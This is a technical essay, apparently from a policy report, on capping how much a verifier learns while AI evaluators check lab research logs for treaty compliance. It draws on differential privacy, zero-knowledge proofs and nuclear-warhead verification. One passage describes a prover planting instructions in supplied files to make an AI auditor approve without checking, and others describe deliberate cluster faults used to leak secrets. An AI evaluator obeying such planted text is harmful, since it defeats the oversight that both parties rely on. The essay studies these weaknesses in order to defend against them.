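A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. A budget of 4 nats, less than a third of that, limits the chance of guessing the code to 0.34, which is a weak guarantee. A cap of 4 nats on the number of histories would allow at most 54 histories and limit the chance to about 1 in 18,000. The guarantees differ because the ledger limits an average, so the system could reveal the whole code about a third of the time and almost nothing otherwise. Keeping the chance of a guess below 0.001 would require a budget of 0.006 nats. Yuan and colleagues also offer stricter versions of the charge that limit such rare, large leaks but make the system somewhat less useful.

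Budgets add up, so *n* answers about the same document at β nats each have a total budget of *n*β. At 4 nats per answer, the upper limit on the chance of guessing the code rises from 34% after one answer to 63% after two and 89% after three. After four, the total exceeds 13.8 nats and the budget no longer limits that chance. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger per document.

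The system was tested by hiding six-digit codes in 96 documents and asking for the code in 48 of them. With no limit on leakage, the code appeared in 46 of the 48 answers. With a limit of 4 or 16 nats it never appeared, though the theory no longer guarantees this at 16 nats. In a different design, where the device sent drafts for the cloud to check, the code never appeared in an answer but reached the cloud in rejected drafts in 5 of the 48 sessions.

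Strict budgets made the system much less useful. On math problems whose numbers the cloud couldn't see, a small model working alone solved 41%. With the cloud's help and no budget limit, it solved 83%, at an average charge of 72 nats. With a 16-nat budget, the combined system solved only 2%, no more than the cloud did without the numbers.

The idea could apply to compliance queries if the parties agreed on a public reference, such as a 1% chance of an alarm on each question. An all-clear given with certainty would then use ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, of the budget, and an alarm given with certainty would use ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. Like an alarm limit, this means that routine answers use little of the budget. If every answer is exact, it also gives the stronger counting guarantee, because at most e^β histories fit within the budget. But step 4 would be unacceptable in an inspection.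 With 2 nats left, the evaluator could report a real violation only 58% of the time, so the parties would have to stop questioning before the budget ran that low.

### The options for the running example

The table shows each method applied to the lab with 3,000 synthetic-data runs. The bit cap is the limit of 40 yes-or-no answers per session that Rowstron suggested.

| Method | What it protects | What it assumes about the verifier's beliefs | Result for the lab |
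|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.1 | any one run | nothing | one count reveals the 3,000 runs to within about 30 |
| Group privacy, total ε = 1 | any 3,000 runs together | nothing | a check with a 1,500-run limit is wrong 42% of the time at a count of 1,000 |
| Randomized response, ε = 1 | the whole log | nothing | one answer, wrong 27% of the time |
| Pufferfish or attribute privacy | the listed pairs of secrets | they are on the agreed list | exact answers to unrelated questions, heavy noise on related ones |
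| Ledger, 4 nats | everything beyond the public reference, on average | nothing for the information limit; equally likely values for the guessing limit | too little for one certain alarm at a 1% reference |
| Cap of 40 bits | all secrets together | nothing | 40 exact answers, any of which may reveal the technique |

The bit cap is the easiest to agree on, because both sides can count answers without estimating each other's beliefs. But it can't hide a one-bit fact, such as whether the lab relies on synthetic data, so the parties also have to control which questions are asked.

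To do so, they could review a query menu using the reasoning behind attribute privacy. They would estimate how much the answer to each question would change if the lab didn't use synthetic data, then drop or reword the questions whose answers would change most. A mistaken estimate would still expose the technique, but the cap would limit what else the verifier could learn.

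## Detecting a violation while revealing nothing about permitted research

The methods compared so far protect forbidden training runs as well as permitted ones, although an agreement does not need to protect the forbidden runs. Without that protection, the verifier can detect violations much more reliably while learning less about everything else.

### Why noise hides a violation

Suppose the agreement bans a certain kind of run. Let *D* be the log of a compliant lab, and *D′* the same log with one forbidden run added. The two logs are neighbors, so ε-differential privacy limits how differently the evaluator can treat them. If *f* is the chance of an alarm for *D* (the false-alarm rate) and *d* is the chance of an alarm for *D′* (the detection rate), then

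*d* ≤ e^ε · *f*

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, ε = 0.1 allows a detection rate of at most 5.5%. An evaluator that ignored the log and raised alarms at random 5% of the time would do almost as well. Detecting the run 95% of the time at the same false-alarm rate requires an ε of at least ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94.

| False-alarm rate | Highest detection rate at ε = 0.1 | ε needed for 50% detection | ε needed for 95% detection |
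|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 2.30 | 2.94 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.91 | 4.55 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 6.21 | 6.86 |

The lower rows are more realistic for regular inspections, because a weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest lab two or three times a year.

At ε = 2.94, the answers can change the verifier's odds about any single run by a factor of up to 19. A verifier who started out 50% sure that the lab had made a particular permitted run could end up 95% sure. Repeating the query doesn't get around the limit, because ε is the total for the whole answer history. Allowing a small δ raises the highest possible detection rate by only δ.

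Larger violations are easier to detect. For a violation made up of *k* runs, the limit on the detection rate becomes e^(*k*ε) · *f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. At ε = 0.1 and 5% false alarms, this no longer restricts detection once *k* reaches 30. But a permitted project of 30 runs has no more protection than a forbidden one of the same size.

### Protecting only permitted records

*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) changes the definition of differential privacy so that it protects only some people. Its algorithms are meant to find members of a target group, such as terrorists, in a social network without exposing anyone else. Everyone in the model is either protected or a target, and the algorithm can find out which only through a costly investigation, such as surveillance or a medical test.

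The guarantee has the same form as differential privacy, but two networks count as neighbors only if they differ in the links of one protected person, so targets get no such protection.

The search starts from one known target and works roughly as follows.

1. Investigate everyone with a link to a known target. Do the same for each new target until no more turn up.
2. Give everyone else a score for closeness to the known targets, such as the number of contacts they share, and add random noise to each score.
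3. Investigate people in order of their noisy scores until another target turns up, then return to step 1.
4. After an agreed number of rounds, publish the list of targets and nothing else.

Step 1 needs no noise because the group of targets it finds depends only on links between targets. A protected person may come under investigation, but nothing about that person can change the group. Step 2 needs noise because the shared contacts may be protected people. The privacy loss therefore grows with the number of separate groups the search finds, not the number of targets. Kearns and colleagues tested the method on two large social networks with artificial target groups.

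A research log has links too, because it records which agent started each job. Suppose the evaluator finds a forbidden run, traces it to the session that launched it, and finds three more forbidden runs from that session. It can report all four runs without adding noise. It needs noise only if it uses permitted jobs, such as one that prepared a shared dataset, to guide its search for a separate group of violations.

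However, the model assumes that an investigation never makes a mistake and that a person's private data do not determine whether that person is a target. Kearns and colleagues, quoted in Motherboard's *Algorithms Claim to Hunt Terrorists While Protecting the Privacy of Others*, leave open whether rigorous guarantees are possible when private data do determine who is a target. Research logs raise this same problem, because a record's contents determine whether it breaks the rules.

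The parties can avoid part of the problem by comparing only compliant logs. Two logs then count as neighbors only if they differ in one record and both obey the agreement. A log with a forbidden run has no neighbors under this definition, so the limit on detection disappears. An exact compliance check satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and no noise, because it gives every compliant log the same answer. But a lab with a borderline project can't be sure that the guarantee covers its log.

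### Questions with one honest answer

The same idea works for whole logs as well as single records. Suppose the verifier may ask only questions to which every compliant lab answers yes, such as "Did capabilities research stay within the 15% cap last week?" If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a compliant lab can produce only one answer history, a string of yeses. The answers therefore leak log₂ 1 = 0 bits beyond the fact that the lab complies.

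This result is stronger than any of the earlier guarantees. It protects a one-bit secret as well as a whole architecture, holds whatever the verifier believed beforehand, and does not weaken as the number of questions grows. The threshold set at the legal limit, which blocked the attack on individual records, was an example of this result.

Cryptographers have a similar idea in *zero knowledge*. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for checking a service that scores AI outputs, lists the three standard properties of a zero-knowledge proof:

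- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier almost always accepts.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, even a cheating prover almost never gets the verifier to accept.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

Cryptographers define the last property exactly using a *simulator*, a program that must produce a transcript that looks just like a real one without having the secret. If such a program exists, the verifier could have run it instead of talking to the prover, so the verifier learns nothing more from the real conversation. When "yes" is the only honest answer, the simulator only has to print "yes" once per question.

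*NanoZK* (2026) uses the same reasoning for proofs about language models. It proves each layer of the model separately, shows that each proof has a simulator, and runs the simulators in sequence to imitate the whole proof. Constant answers combine just as easily, so a thousand of them reveal no more than one does.

A zero-knowledge proof still reveals whatever the statement it proves implies. In an example from *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), an AI drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit for duty, and the employer should learn nothing about the confidential data "beyond what the claim itself reveals".

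An evaluator can also easily achieve privacy without soundness. If it printed "yes" without opening the log, it would have a perfect simulator but would never detect a violation. A prover might try to make a real evaluator do the same by planting instructions in the files it supplies. Rowstron accepts that an AI auditor has to read the files and so can't avoid such instructions entirely, but has both sides sign a running fingerprint of everything the auditor reads, so the prover can't later deny having supplied a file that contains them.

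The simulator must also imitate everything else the verifier can observe, including delays, refusals and outages. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that commercial AI services give correct results, handles this by listing what the verifier may learn outside the proof. The list includes the number of tokens in the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of the output, the rules for refusing a request, and a public log of outages. The refusal rules and the outage log must not depend on secrets. The list deliberately excludes other information, such as a running count of all requests.

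A compliance agreement could have a similar list that includes the number of records and the dates of the questions. The list could omit response times if every answer took a fixed time, but the 20 minutes that Rowstron suggests would make a session of 40 questions last more than 13 hours.

### Checking warheads without seeing them

Nuclear inspectors have long had to confirm something about a secret object without learning how it works. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an early example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors distinguished banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

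Later systems put an *information barrier* between the measurement and the inspector. A detector records radiation from the warhead, a sealed computer analyzes it, and the inspector sees only "go" or "no-go". Cankaya describes two such systems. CIVET runs software that both sides developed together on simple hardware that both can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware that only analyzes a compressed radiation spectrum. If every genuine warhead gets a "go", the display reveals nothing else about its design.

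But both sides have to trust the electronics that handle the secret. A hidden circuit could leak the measurement to the inspector or show "go" for a fake. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid this problem in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Their method compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and the detectors never record the design.

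A source sends neutrons through the warhead to a set of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the inside. Before the inspection, the host secretly *preloads* each detector with enough counts that the expected total for a genuine warhead is the same agreed number at every detector.

Suppose that number is 5,000. If a genuine warhead would let 1,000 neutrons reach one detector and 3,000 reach another, the host preloads the detectors with 4,000 and 2,000. After the measurement, both show about 5,000, and the image is blank. If a fake lets 1,500 neutrons reach the first detector, its total is about 5,500, which is about seven standard deviations too high, so the inspector can be nearly certain that something is wrong.

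The inspector also has to make sure that the host did not preload the detectors to suit a fake. The host therefore prepares two sets, and the inspector randomly assigns one to the reference warhead and the other to the warhead under inspection. A host who matched one set to the genuine warhead and the other to a fake has a 50% chance of getting caught. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of escaping is 1 in 32.

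Repeated measurements could still leak the design if the preloads were exact. Neutron counts vary randomly, with a variance equal to their average. With exact preloads of 4,000 and 2,000, both detectors would average 5,000, but their standard deviations would be about 32 and 55. An inspector who measured often enough could use this difference to reconstruct the image.

Glaser and colleagues prevent this by making the preloads vary randomly in the same way, which happens naturally if the host creates them with a neutron source. The variance is then 5,000 for both detectors (4,000 + 1,000 for the first and 2,000 + 3,000 for the second), so both have a standard deviation of about 71. Every total for a genuine warhead comes from the same distribution, so an inspector could simulate the results with a random-number generator.

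Averaging many measurements doesn't help the inspector either, because the average approaches 5,000, which both sides already knew. If the host instead added fresh noise to a secret count, averaging would help the inspector estimate it. The host must still use a fresh preload for each measurement. If two measurements shared one, subtracting one total from the other would cancel the preload, and the spread of the differences would reveal the hidden count.

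In 2016 Philippe, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated the principle in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They used non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

For AI, the closest equivalent is checking whether a lab is running an approved model. Cankaya considers this task unambiguous because the model either matches an entry on the approved list or doesn't. A research log has no fixed reference to compare against, because permitted experiments should change from month to month. The evaluator has to judge unfamiliar work, so it is much harder to guarantee that every compliant lab will get a yes.

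### Questions wider than the rule

A question reveals nothing about a compliant lab only if it is no stricter than the rule it checks. The parties can test this without opening the log by trying to think of a compliant lab that the question would flag. If they find one, the question can leak information about permitted research.

For example, a verifier who wants an early warning may ask whether capabilities research stayed below 10% when the cap is 15%. A lab at 12% is compliant but fails this check. The question "Does any record mention technique Y?" has the same flaw if the agreement bans Y only in large runs, since a lab may have tested Y on a small model or written a safety paper about it.

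The parties could widen the rule to match the question. If the cap were 10%, or the agreement banned all work on Y, a compliant lab would again have only one possible answer. But the lab would then have to give up harmless research to keep its secrets.

Honest verifiers have good reasons to ask some wider questions. For example, a lab might split one forbidden run into five smaller ones, each just below the limit, and a question about single runs would miss them. The parties can allow a few wider questions and count only those toward the leakage cap. With 1,000 exact checks of the rules and 20 wider yes-or-no questions, a compliant lab can leak at most 20 bits.

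Cankaya wants the evaluator to be able to recheck old records with better software, because a cheater would then have to fool programs that don't exist yet. Rechecking reveals nothing new about a compliant lab if the rule stays the same. But if the verifier checks January's records against a rule from June, it may flag a lab that obeyed every rule in force in January.

### Rules and proofs that name an architecture

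Even a question that matches its rule can reveal a secret if the rule is about the secret. Under the first rule on Cankaya's sample list for an agreement between the United States and China, the parties would keep their models' written reasoning readable and not develop frontier AI with "neuralese" architectures. A neuralese model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read, rather than in words.

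Every compliant lab answers yes to "Has the lab avoided neuralese?", but that answer rules out a family of designs. A verifier who thought there was a one-in-four chance that the lab was working on a neuralese model gains about 0.42 bits from the yes. A zero-knowledge proof can't prevent this leak, because the information is part of the claim being proved. The parties have to weigh the leak when they write the rule. A rule that only required readable reasoning might reveal less, since it would leave open how the lab achieves it.

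Setting up a zero-knowledge proof can also reveal an architecture. Cankaya notes that standard proof systems for AI models hide the weights but require the number of layers, the number of attention heads and similar details to be public, because they determine the proof's structure. In the running example, the verifier would learn much of the 12-bit description of the lab's architecture before asking any questions. Cankaya also cites a newer system by Guo, Qu, Guo and Zhang that hides the architecture and reveals only the model's approximate scale, but it works for convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images.

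### False alarms that depend on the secret

Suppose the menu contains only exact checks of the rules, but the evaluator wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its answers about a compliant lab. Whether these errors leak anything depends on their cause. If they occur purely by chance, a simulator can reproduce them by reporting violations at random 1% of the time, so the verifier learns nothing from them.

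An AI evaluator's mistakes probably depend on what it reads. If the lab is testing an unusual kind of recurrent layer, the evaluator may keep mistaking the code for neuralese. The false alarms would then reveal which weeks the lab worked on that layer. If the secret fully determines which answers are wrong, 1,000 questions with a 1% false-alarm rate can leak up to 81 bits, slightly more than the 80-bit cap on one of Rowstron's sessions. The maximum falls to about 11 bits at a 0.1% rate and about 1.5 bits at 0.01%.

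The total number of alarms can also reveal permitted research. Suppose the evaluator wrongly flags 0.5% of answers for labs that use architecture A and 1.5% for labs that use architecture B. After 1,000 questions, a lab with A will have about 5 false alarms and a lab with B about 15. If the two architectures are equally likely, a verifier that guesses B when there are 10 or more alarms, and A otherwise, will be right about 95% of the time.

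One remedy is to have a second evaluator check each alarm before it leaves the isolated environment. If two evaluators each made independent mistakes 1% of the time, both would be wrong only 0.01% of the time. But a strange architecture that confuses one AI may well confuse the other, and a second check creates another chance to dismiss a real violation.

The evaluator could instead hide its mistakes among random false alarms. If it randomly turned 5% of its all-clears into alarms, the maximum leakage over 1,000 questions would fall from 81 bits to about 42. A compliant lab would then face about 50 extra false alarms, and investigating them could reveal more than the noise had hidden.

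Testing the evaluator's accuracy alone won't reveal this kind of leak. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the transcript of a debate between AI systems can disclose a hidden fact. Small changes to the transcript can barely affect task performance while disclosure grows at least in proportion to the length of the exchange, until it levels off. The paper recommends checking cumulative disclosure separately from accuracy, including what the verifier can learn when an exchange breaks off early.

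To test whether a compliance evaluator leaks information about permitted research, the parties could write artificial logs that all obey the rules but differ in one secret, such as the architecture, and compare how often each version sets off a false alarm. They would need many thousands of test questions to show that the rates for two versions differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, and they would have to think of the right secrets to vary.

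In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) reports that work on minimal disclosure has demonstrated a method for measuring and reducing leakage in six bounded verification tasks. Daley does not name the tasks or give the amounts, and cautions that the work does not establish the same protection for a whole monitoring regime facing a hostile state. A task with a fixed input and a clear correct answer is also a much easier test than a research log that changes every week.

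### Faults on purpose

In the design that Cankaya published in June 2026, some of the machines that read the secret records belong to the verifier, so a malicious verifier may not have to wait for honest mistakes.

The evaluation environment is inside the prover's data center and might take up only three server racks. It contains at least three small clusters of computers, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one that a third party trusts. The clusters have different suppliers, hardware and software, so one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each has its own *air gap*, meaning that it has no connection to outside networks.

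1. The verifier sends in the fingerprints of the records it wants to check. They travel over an optical link that carries light in only one direction, and the prover can watch the link to make sure that nothing comes back.
2. The prover supplies the matching records, and optical splitters send identical copies to all the clusters.
3. Each cluster checks the records against the fingerprints, repeats the original computation, and looks for violations.
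4. The clusters compare their results. If they disagree, nothing leaves.
5. If they agree, the result goes out through a relay that the prover controls. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes any message hidden in the light itself, and it can also send results in batches or at random times.
6. Both sides receive the result. The verifier's own cluster also gets a copy of what the relay sent, so it can check that the prover did not change anything.

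Step 3 needs fast AI chips that both sides might distrust. Cankaya would have a simple, trusted device give the chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed result, so a compromised chip can't just copy it. The trusted device then compares the chip's result with the claimed one.

If there is no violation, the output can contain only the fingerprints that the verifier sent in. The verifier already has those, so a simulator would only have to repeat them. If there is a violation, the output could identify the fingerprints of the suspicious records without showing their contents.

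Step 4 is the weak point. The verifier's cluster has read the records, and although it can't send out a message of its own, it can block the answer by returning a wrong result, because nothing is released when the clusters disagree. The verifier can program its cluster to do this only when, for example, the lab's model uses recurrent layers. The verifier can then find out whether the model uses them by seeing whether an answer is released, even though the question was a harmless one about the compute cap.

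Cankaya counts each fault as one bit of leakage and proposes that the parties agree in advance on a fault rate above which they become suspicious. They can't forbid faults altogether, because even when the prover is honest, a stray particle can flip a bit and computers can round differently. To make rounding differences rarer, Cankaya would have the prover record details that affect the arithmetic, such as how many requests the chips processed together.

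The parties would also have to consider when a fault happens. If the verifier's cluster may cause one fault in 1,000 questions, it can choose which answer to spoil, and that choice can reveal about 10 bits, as with a limit on alarms. Ten faults in the same 1,000 questions can reveal about 78 bits.

Releasing fewer results would shrink this channel. The clusters could finish a month's checks, then send one all-clear for the whole month, or nothing if they disagreed about any check. The verifier would see at most 12 outcomes a year, which limits the leakage from faults to 12 bits a year, provided the prover doesn't reveal which check failed. But a single accidental glitch would hold up the results for the entire month, and a real violation might stay hidden for weeks.

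Another option is to accept any result on which two of the three clusters agree. The verifier's cluster could not then block an answer by itself, so its faults would be invisible from outside. However, the prover and a friendly third party could outvote it and clear a lab that had broken the rules.

Retries need a limit too. If the clusters repeat a check after every disagreement, a malicious cluster can send different messages by failing once, twice or three times. Hiding the number of attempts would close that channel only if the final answer also came at a fixed time. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage, if any, the parties should accept from technical failures and retries.

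## Setting and spending a leakage budget over years of inspection

An agreement that lasts for years has to state how many bits the verifier may receive and what assurance the verifier gets in return. The assurance is easier to calculate, and it determines how often the verifier has to ask questions.

### How many checks the verifier needs

Cankaya proposes checking random samples of the records. If a share *p* of the records break the rules, and every check finds a violation where there is one, then *n* checks find at least one violation with probability

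1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

| Checks, all clean | Highest share of violations, with 95% confidence | Chance of catching violations in 0.1% of records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,000 checks give the same assurance for a billion records as for a million. The lab in the running example logs only 10,000 records a year, so 3,000 checks would cover nearly a third of them. If ten records break the rules, this sample misses all ten about 3% of the time. But a violator may need only one large run, and the sample misses a single forbidden record 70% of the time.

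The evaluator can improve those odds by sampling GPU-hours instead of records, which makes larger runs more likely to be selected. A million chips provide 8.76 billion GPU-hours a year. A run that uses 20,000 chips for a week takes 3.36 million of them, so 3,000 draws have a 68% chance of including it, compared with 30% when sampling records. This works only if the GPU-hours in the log are accurate, which the parties have to check in some other way.

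The verifier also needs more checks if the evaluator misses violations. If the evaluator overlooks 20% of the violations it reads, the verifier needs about 3,750 checks to get the assurance that the table gives for 3,000.

### One verdict or 3,000

The evaluator doesn't have to report each check separately.

| What the evaluator reports | Cap in bits |
|---|---|
| 3,000 separate answers | 3,000 |
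| separate answers, stopping at the third alarm | 32 |
| one verdict for each month's checks | 12 |
| one verdict for the whole year | 1 |

If every answer is an all-clear, the verifier ends the year equally sure of the lab in all four cases. Batching therefore costs an honest verifier nothing while the lab complies and the evaluator is accurate. (With exact checks of the rules and a perfect evaluator, a compliant lab leaks nothing in any row. The caps limit the damage from mistakes and from questions wider than the rules.)

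Batching makes the verifier wait longer for an alarm, and the alarm doesn't identify which record caused it or how many violations there were. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the size of the batch. If the evaluator wrongly flags one clean record in 1,000, a batch of 3,000 clean records has a 95% chance of setting off an alarm. To keep that chance below 5%, the evaluator can make at most one such mistake in about 58,000 checks.

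A program that repeats a logged computation and compares the results might be that reliable. An AI that judges whether a project counts as capabilities research almost certainly isn't, given how often Rowstron's evaluator changed its verdicts between runs. For questions of judgment, the parties could trigger the alarm only when the number of flagged records exceeds a threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per record, a clean batch of 3,000 would produce about 30 flags, and more than 45 less than 1% of the time. But with a threshold of 45, the verifier would have an even chance of an alarm only when about 0.5% of the records broke the rules, five times the share that perfect checks can rule out.

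### Who picks the records

In Cankaya's design, the verifier names the fingerprints it wants checked, and free choice of records made the earlier searches so efficient. The two sides could draw the sample together instead.

1. The lab commits to its records, as before.
2. Each side picks a secret random number and sends the other a cryptographic commitment to it.
3. Both reveal their numbers, and the evaluator adds them to get the seed for a random-number generator that selects the records.

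Neither side can steer the draw as long as the other picks its number at random. But a side that saw the other's number first could refuse to reveal its own if it disliked the result, so the agreement has to treat refusal as a fault.

Joint drawing stops the verifier from targeting a chosen record, but the verifier can still identify a record by combining answers from repeated draws. Suppose one of the 10,000 records mentions technique Y, and the evaluator repeatedly draws 3,000 of them and reports whether any in the sample mentions it. Each answer rules out some candidates, and after about 20 draws usually only one is left. For questions like this, each record should therefore enter only one draw.

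An honest verifier with a tip loses the most from random sampling. If a former employee points to one night in March, a random sample will probably miss the relevant job. The parties can reserve a few targeted questions for such cases and count each as a full bit against the leakage budget.

Labels can also leak information. Cankaya would let the prover publish rough descriptions of what groups of fingerprints contain, so that the verifier can ask for records of a particular type. In a research log, marking each of 10,000 records as a training run or an agent session could disclose up to 10,000 bits, far more than any of the answers. Instead, the evaluator can read the labels inside the isolated environment and draw a fixed number of records of each type, which gives the verifier most of the benefit of published labels.

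### A budget for one year

Suppose the parties agree on a leakage budget of 20 bits a year. They choose bits because a cap in bits covers every secret in the log, whereas a differential privacy parameter ε small enough to protect single records would also hide a single violation. They can track ε separately for questions about noisy counts.

The year might then run as follows.

1. Before it begins, the parties fix the menu. It contains exact checks of the rules, six wider yes-or-no questions, and three targeted questions in which the verifier may fill in a week or a type of job from a short list.
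2. Each month they jointly draw 250 of the previous month's records, which makes 3,000 a year.
3. The evaluator checks those records and the 15% cap, and combines the results into one verdict, "clear" or "alarm". Answers to any wider or targeted questions go into the same package.
4. The package leaves on a fixed day. If the clusters of computers in the evaluation environment disagree about anything in it, nothing leaves, and the month's checks join the next month's.
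5. The monthly process stops at the second alarm or the second fault.

With these limits, the monthly verdicts and faults can form 1,169 different histories, or 10.2 bits. The nine optional questions add nine bits, for a total of 19.2 bits. Without step 5, the monthly results alone could carry 19 bits.

The verifier should see as few kinds of failure as possible. Cankaya distinguishes three: the prover can't produce a record that matches its fingerprint, a repeated computation gives a different result, or the clusters disagree. Reporting each of these separately from ordinary alarms would give each month five possible outcomes and raise the cap, without stopping rules, from 19 bits to 28. The procedure above treats the first two as alarms. This slows the investigation because an alarm doesn't show whether a record is missing, which means that the prover has failed the check outright, or a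 result is different, which may be a technical problem.

A budget of 20 bits is small compared with a 256-bit key, but it exceeds the 12.1 bits that describe the lab's architecture. Even if the lab complies and the evaluator makes no mistakes, a hostile verifier could get up to nine bits from its nine optional questions and 6.3 from the timing of deliberate faults. The cap alone therefore can't protect the architecture, and the prover has to check whether the nine questions bear on it.

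Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the 6.3 bits, because the verifier would no longer need its own machines in the room. Cankaya has since written that the draft underestimated how soon such proofs will be practical. One proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one GPU, so 3,000 proofs would take 28 days. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much GPU time, which is still trivial for a lab with a million chips. But these proofs confirm that a known model produced a given output, which doesn't settle whether a project was capabilities research.

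### The ledger

Both sides keep a copy of a ledger and sign every entry. Each entry records the date, the question, the fingerprints and random seed used for the sample, the output or its absence, the amount deducted from the leakage budget and the running total. Each entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous one, as in Rowstron's system, so neither side can later remove a refusal or an awkward answer.

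The ledger should record how much each query could reveal before it is answered. If it counted only surprising answers, the remaining budget would depend on the secret records and would itself need protection. The ledger also has to include exchanges that ended early. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that transcripts kept for auditing can expose information to later readers, and suggests restricting access to them. The full ledger should therefore go only to the people who need it for auditing.

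An evaluator that always answered "clear" would produce a perfect ledger, so the parties need to test it. Opoku and Banahene use a *negative control*, a deliberately bad candidate that their audit must reject before any other result counts. A third party could do the same for the lab by planting a fake forbidden run in a separate batch each month. If the evaluator missed it, the package would stay inside and the ledger would record a fault. A correct result would reveal nothing, because everyone would already know it.

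Before they sign, the parties should also run an artificial log from a perfectly compliant lab through a whole year of checks to see whether it passes. Opoku and Banahene found that even a perfect synthetic dataset could not pass one standard statistical method at the tolerance they recommend, with 16,000 records to test it on.

### When the budget runs out

If inspections stopped once the leakage budget was spent, a lab could escape them by provoking one fault in January and another in February. If they continued as before, the budget would not limit leakage. The agreement has to provide for each case separately.

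Once the verifier has used its nine optional questions, it must wait for the budget to refill before asking more, but the monthly checks continue. After a second fault, the parties inspect or replace the evaluation hardware and then restart the checks, and the extra outcomes count against next year's budget. After a second alarm, the case moves to the kind of procedure Cankaya calls for, in which disclosure increases by agreed levels and ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The 20-bit budget does not cover what inspectors see at that stage. The prover should therefore treat a false alarm as a serious leakage risk, even though the alarm itself reveals very little.

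### Delay and refills

Releasing an answer later doesn't reduce the number of bits leaked, but it can make them less valuable. An answer released in September about March reveals little about what the lab is doing now. But some violations need a quick response. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The parties can avoid much of this conflict by releasing answers to the exact rule checks promptly and delaying only answers to the wider questions, since those are the ones that can reveal permitted research.

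A budget that never refilled would also be restrictive, since 20 bits spread over ten years would allow only two bits a year. The argument for refilling it is that secrets lose value over time, as when a lab replaces its architecture or a competitor publishes the same idea. But if the budget refills every January, the verifier can use 20 bits in December and 20 more in January, while the secrets are still the same. Limiting the total to 20 bits over any 12 consecutive months prevents this.

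Some secrets, such as whether a site does military work, may stay sensitive for decades, and a budget that refills every year would allow 200 bits to leak in ten years. Since a ledger of bits doesn't show which secret each bit revealed, the parties would have to exclude questions that touch on such secrets or give them a separate budget that never refills.

Daley notes that the tools that detect violations can also draw unintended conclusions from compliance data. A series of summary reports may show how often a lab runs experiments, especially when combined with power use, satellite images, hiring and publications. The prover therefore has to consider what an adversary may infer from stored answers with future AI systems as well as current ones. This is a reason for caution about refilling the budget, because a refill assumes that last year's answers are harmless.

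Under the counting cap, twenty bits of answers can multiply the chance of guessing a secret by at most about a million. Better analysis lets the verifier get closer to that limit but not beyond it, so a budget based on the cap will stay reliable longer than one based on what today's best attack can extract. New outside information can still raise the starting chance, and a bit that seemed harmless may later reveal a secret when combined with other information.

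Daley also wants limits on how long anyone keeps the data. A treaty can require an inspection body to delete its answers, but it can't ensure that a foreign intelligence service does the same. Deleting the lab's own records is more effective, because the evaluator can't answer new questions about records that no longer exist. The parties would then lose Cankaya's option of rechecking old records with better software, so they would need to agree on a retention period, perhaps two or three years.

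### Allied verifiers

Each of Rowstron's tickets covers one session with one verifier. Three allies with one session each could receive a total of 240 bits, nearly enough for a 256-bit key. If an agreement gave each of ten members its own 20 bits, their combined cap would be 200 bits. Separate privacy budgets in ε also add up.

The safest rule is to treat all verifiers as one, with a single ledger and budget. The prover can't tell which governments share intelligence, and a neutral state may later sell its answers. Sending every answer to all members also saves allies from using up a bit of the budget to repeat a question.

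However, ten states sharing nine optional questions would compete for them, and a member friendly to the prover could waste its share on useless ones. The members could instead let a joint body choose the questions. Daley's example agreement between the United States and China has a jointly governed technical secretariat, which receives the reports and requests access when the evidence suggests a violation. Such a secretariat could also keep the ledger, but every member would have to trust its choice of questions.

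### Inspection quotas

Negotiators have argued over small budgets for access before. In the early 1960s, a ban on all nuclear tests seemed to require on-site inspections, because seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to Time's *World test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, after the United States had suggested 20. In November 1961 it withdrew the idea, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

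Daley describes each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. No seismologist had calculated either one. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that even Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

Counting inspections over a longer period was one way to narrow the gap. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Wiesner suggested to Kennedy a quota of 15 inspections in the Soviet Union over five years, with additional quotas for the seismically active Kurile Islands. The Soviet side had objected that the United States could use all its inspections in one year and then break the treaty, so Wiesner also suggested a limit of four in any one year. A leakage budget could use the same two limits, with 100 bits over five years and no more than 27 in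 any 12 months.

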